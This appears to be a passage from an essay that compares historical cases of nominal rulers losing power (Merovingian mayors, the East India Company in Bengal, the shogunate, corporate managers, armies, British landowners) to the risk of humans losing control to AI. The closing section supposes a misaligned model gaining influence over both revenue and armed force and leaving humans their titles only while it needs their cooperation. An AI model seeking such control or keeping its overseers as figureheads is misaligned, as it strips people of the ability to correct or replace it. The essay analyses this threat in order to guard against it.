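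Company managers have gained more independence than civil servants. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means judged that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest US companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough to outvote them. These companies held 58% of the combined wealth of the 200. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin objected in 1974 that the evidence was thin for many of the companies and that families might still control some of them.

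Managers took over companies' daily decisions but not the companies' property. Courts can punish a manager who steals, and rival managers can offer shareholders a better price in a takeover. Directors can also dismiss a chief executive, as General Motors' directors did in 1992 after heavy losses.

The power to dismiss people depends on being able to replace everyone who would leave. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Nobody questioned its legal right to do so, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, and Altman was back within five days.

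Armies are a harder test of legal authority, because soldiers could ignore a dismissal. In April 1951 President Truman removed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly opposed Truman's strategy in the Korean War, and MacArthur complied and went home. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so generals must keep asking civilians for money.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1957) credited this kind of obedience mainly to officers' professional ethic. Peter Feaver (2003) put more weight on whether civilians watch officers and whether officers expect punishment. Both explanations would be harder to apply if only the army's own members could watch or punish it.

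### The landowners who kept their land

Britain's landed aristocracy lost its power to industrialists and voters, not to the agents who managed its estates. An official survey in the 1870s showed that about 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. These landowners also dominated Parliament. The courts continued to protect their property even as they lost power. The AI researcher Beren Millidge treats this history as a warning to humans who expect to stay in charge by owning capital.

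In *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), the historian David Cannadine dates the decline from about 1880 and blames cheap imported grain, which cut rents, and wider voting rights. Arno Mayer (1981) argued that Europe's old nobility stayed dominant until the First World War. F. M. L. Thompson suggested that as much as a quarter of England was sold within a few years after the war, but John Beckett and Michael Turner later put the figure much lower.

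In August 1911 Britain's House of Lords voted 131 to 114 to give up its veto over most laws, because the government had threatened to create hundreds of new lords who would outvote the existing ones. New taxes on inherited estates were also lawful, so secure property rights did not protect aristocratic landowners from a change in who made the law.

### What the losses had in common

| Who held the title | Who controlled revenue | Who controlled armed force | Could the holder replace them? |
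|---|---|---|---|
| The last Merovingian kings | The mayors | The mayors | No |
| Mughal emperors, in Bengal after 1765 | The Company | The Company | No |
| Japanese emperors after 1615 | The shogun and regional lords | The shogun and regional lords | No |
| British ministers | Officials whom Parliament could check | Separate armed forces | Yes |
| Shareholders | Managers | The state | Yes, with difficulty |
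| Civilian governments with loyal armies | Civilian officials | Generals | Yes |
| British landowners | Their own agents | The state | Yes, but their power went to others |

In the Merovingian, Mughal and Japanese cases, the people who did the ruler's work controlled both revenue and armed force. A ruler who still has one can use it to recover the other, by hiring other soldiers or by using loyal ones to take back the revenue. A ruler with neither has little to bargain with except the title.

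This pattern doesn't explain every case. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful, so an army can often take power without controlling revenue first. Rulers may also be weak before they lose revenue and force. Several late Merovingian kings came to the throne as children, and Bengal's governors had stopped obeying the emperor well before the Company became diwan in 1765.

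Control of records alone seems to have mattered less. It helped the Company collect revenue without its Indian deputies, but ministers have stayed in charge of the civil servants who keep government records.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

An AI-run utility today looks more like a company with powerful managers than like a Merovingian court, because its dispatch software doesn't collect taxes or command soldiers. Mayors of the palace and shoguns also wanted power for their families, whereas an AI system may have no such ambition. A utility that has kept a second supplier or a manual crew can replace its software without using force.

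Other differences make AI look more dangerous. The Mughals' two officers could check each other because they had separate interests. If a tax agency and an army both relied on the same AI model, separating them might achieve little, because a misaligned model could influence both revenue and force without anyone having decided to combine them.

The mayors, the Company and the shoguns also kept the old rulers in place partly because nobles, princes and soldiers still cared about the title. An AI system would have the same reason to let humans keep their titles only while it needed the cooperation of people who cared about those titles.

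Japan's emperor regained a government because some regional lords had kept their own land, taxes and troops throughout the Tokugawa period. A utility trying to take back control from its dispatch system would similarly need people and equipment that had never depended on that system.
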